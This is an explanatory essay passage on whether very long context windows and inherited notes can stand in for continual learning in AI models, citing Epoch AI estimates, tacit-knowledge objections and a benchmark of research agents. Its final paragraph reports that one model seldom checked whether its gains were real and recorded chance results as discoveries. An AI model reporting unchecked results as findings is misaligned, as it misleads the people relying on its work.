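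Epoch AI agrees that continual learning is one of the biggest obstacles to making AI useful, but suggests that very long contexts could provide much of it. A model that has its earlier attempts and corrections in view can learn from them without any change to its weights. The essay, written when Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model, notes that Aman Sanger of the coding company Cursor and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy have raised similar ideas. It estimates how much experience would fit into a context window:

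| Record | Tokens | Working time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two screenshots per second | 1 million | About half an hour |
| Two screenshots per second | 10 million | About six hours |
| Two screenshots per second | 10 billion | About eight months |
| Text read and thoughts in words | About 36 million | One year |

The last row assumes that a worker reads and thinks the equivalent of about 100,000 tokens a day, so a million tokens hold ten days of work. Epoch AI expected context windows to grow quickly because they had been growing 30-fold each year. At that pace, they would have grown from one million tokens in April 2025 to more than 100 million by late 2026, but the leading models still have windows of about a million. The models have become far better at using those windows, which the essay also predicted.

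A text summary of events loses much of what an experienced researcher knows, because that knowledge is tacit, meaning the researcher can use it but could not easily write it down. Epoch AI partly accepts this objection and offers two ways around it. A model could use idle time to review its records and connect new information with old. Or it could store its experience as learned key and value vectors, the form in which a transformer keeps the tokens it has processed, which can hold more than a summary in words. Neither would require new weights, and the second could preserve something much closer to an internal model of what the system has read.

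A model that stores more information also won't necessarily use it well. In 2025, models running a simulated vending business sometimes lost large sums long before their context windows were full, and users found that a model could keep returning to earlier mistakes until they had to start a new conversation. Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. Longer tasks also slow research, because a team that waits weeks for each result can try fewer ideas in sequence. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom the essay quotes, considers this the best argument for long timelines.

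Much of the lasting memory could instead pass from one model to the next. An agent leaves notes and documentation, which its successor inherits and compresses. Developers can include the useful parts in the next round of training, so the knowledge reaches the weights months later. A company that releases models often might not need any single model to keep learning. Understanding then accumulates in the developer as a whole, including its staff, code and records, though people or models must still choose what to keep.

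It also weakens the sceptical argument considerably. If METR is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and if the models Anthropic uses internally, like its public ones, keep fixed weights between releases, then AI can speed up AI research a great deal without a lasting internal model of anything. The argument still applies to problems that no one can divide into well-specified tasks or explain fully in notes. ronbodkin cites a related argument by Tom Reed that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If so, even perfect recall could not supply that data, because it does not exist yet.

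*TasteVal* directly measures, on a small scale, whether models build on what they learn. Its Researcher could keep notes, and each run lasted up to five days. After the first 30 hours of computing, 21 percent of runs with GPT-5 improved their chosen solution, compared with 43 percent of runs with Fable 5.1. Older models mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution. Newer ones evidently get more from their earlier experiments, without any change to their weights. But Fable 5.1 seldom checked whether a gain was real, and an agent that records a chance result as a discovery will carry that mistake into every later experiment that relies on it.
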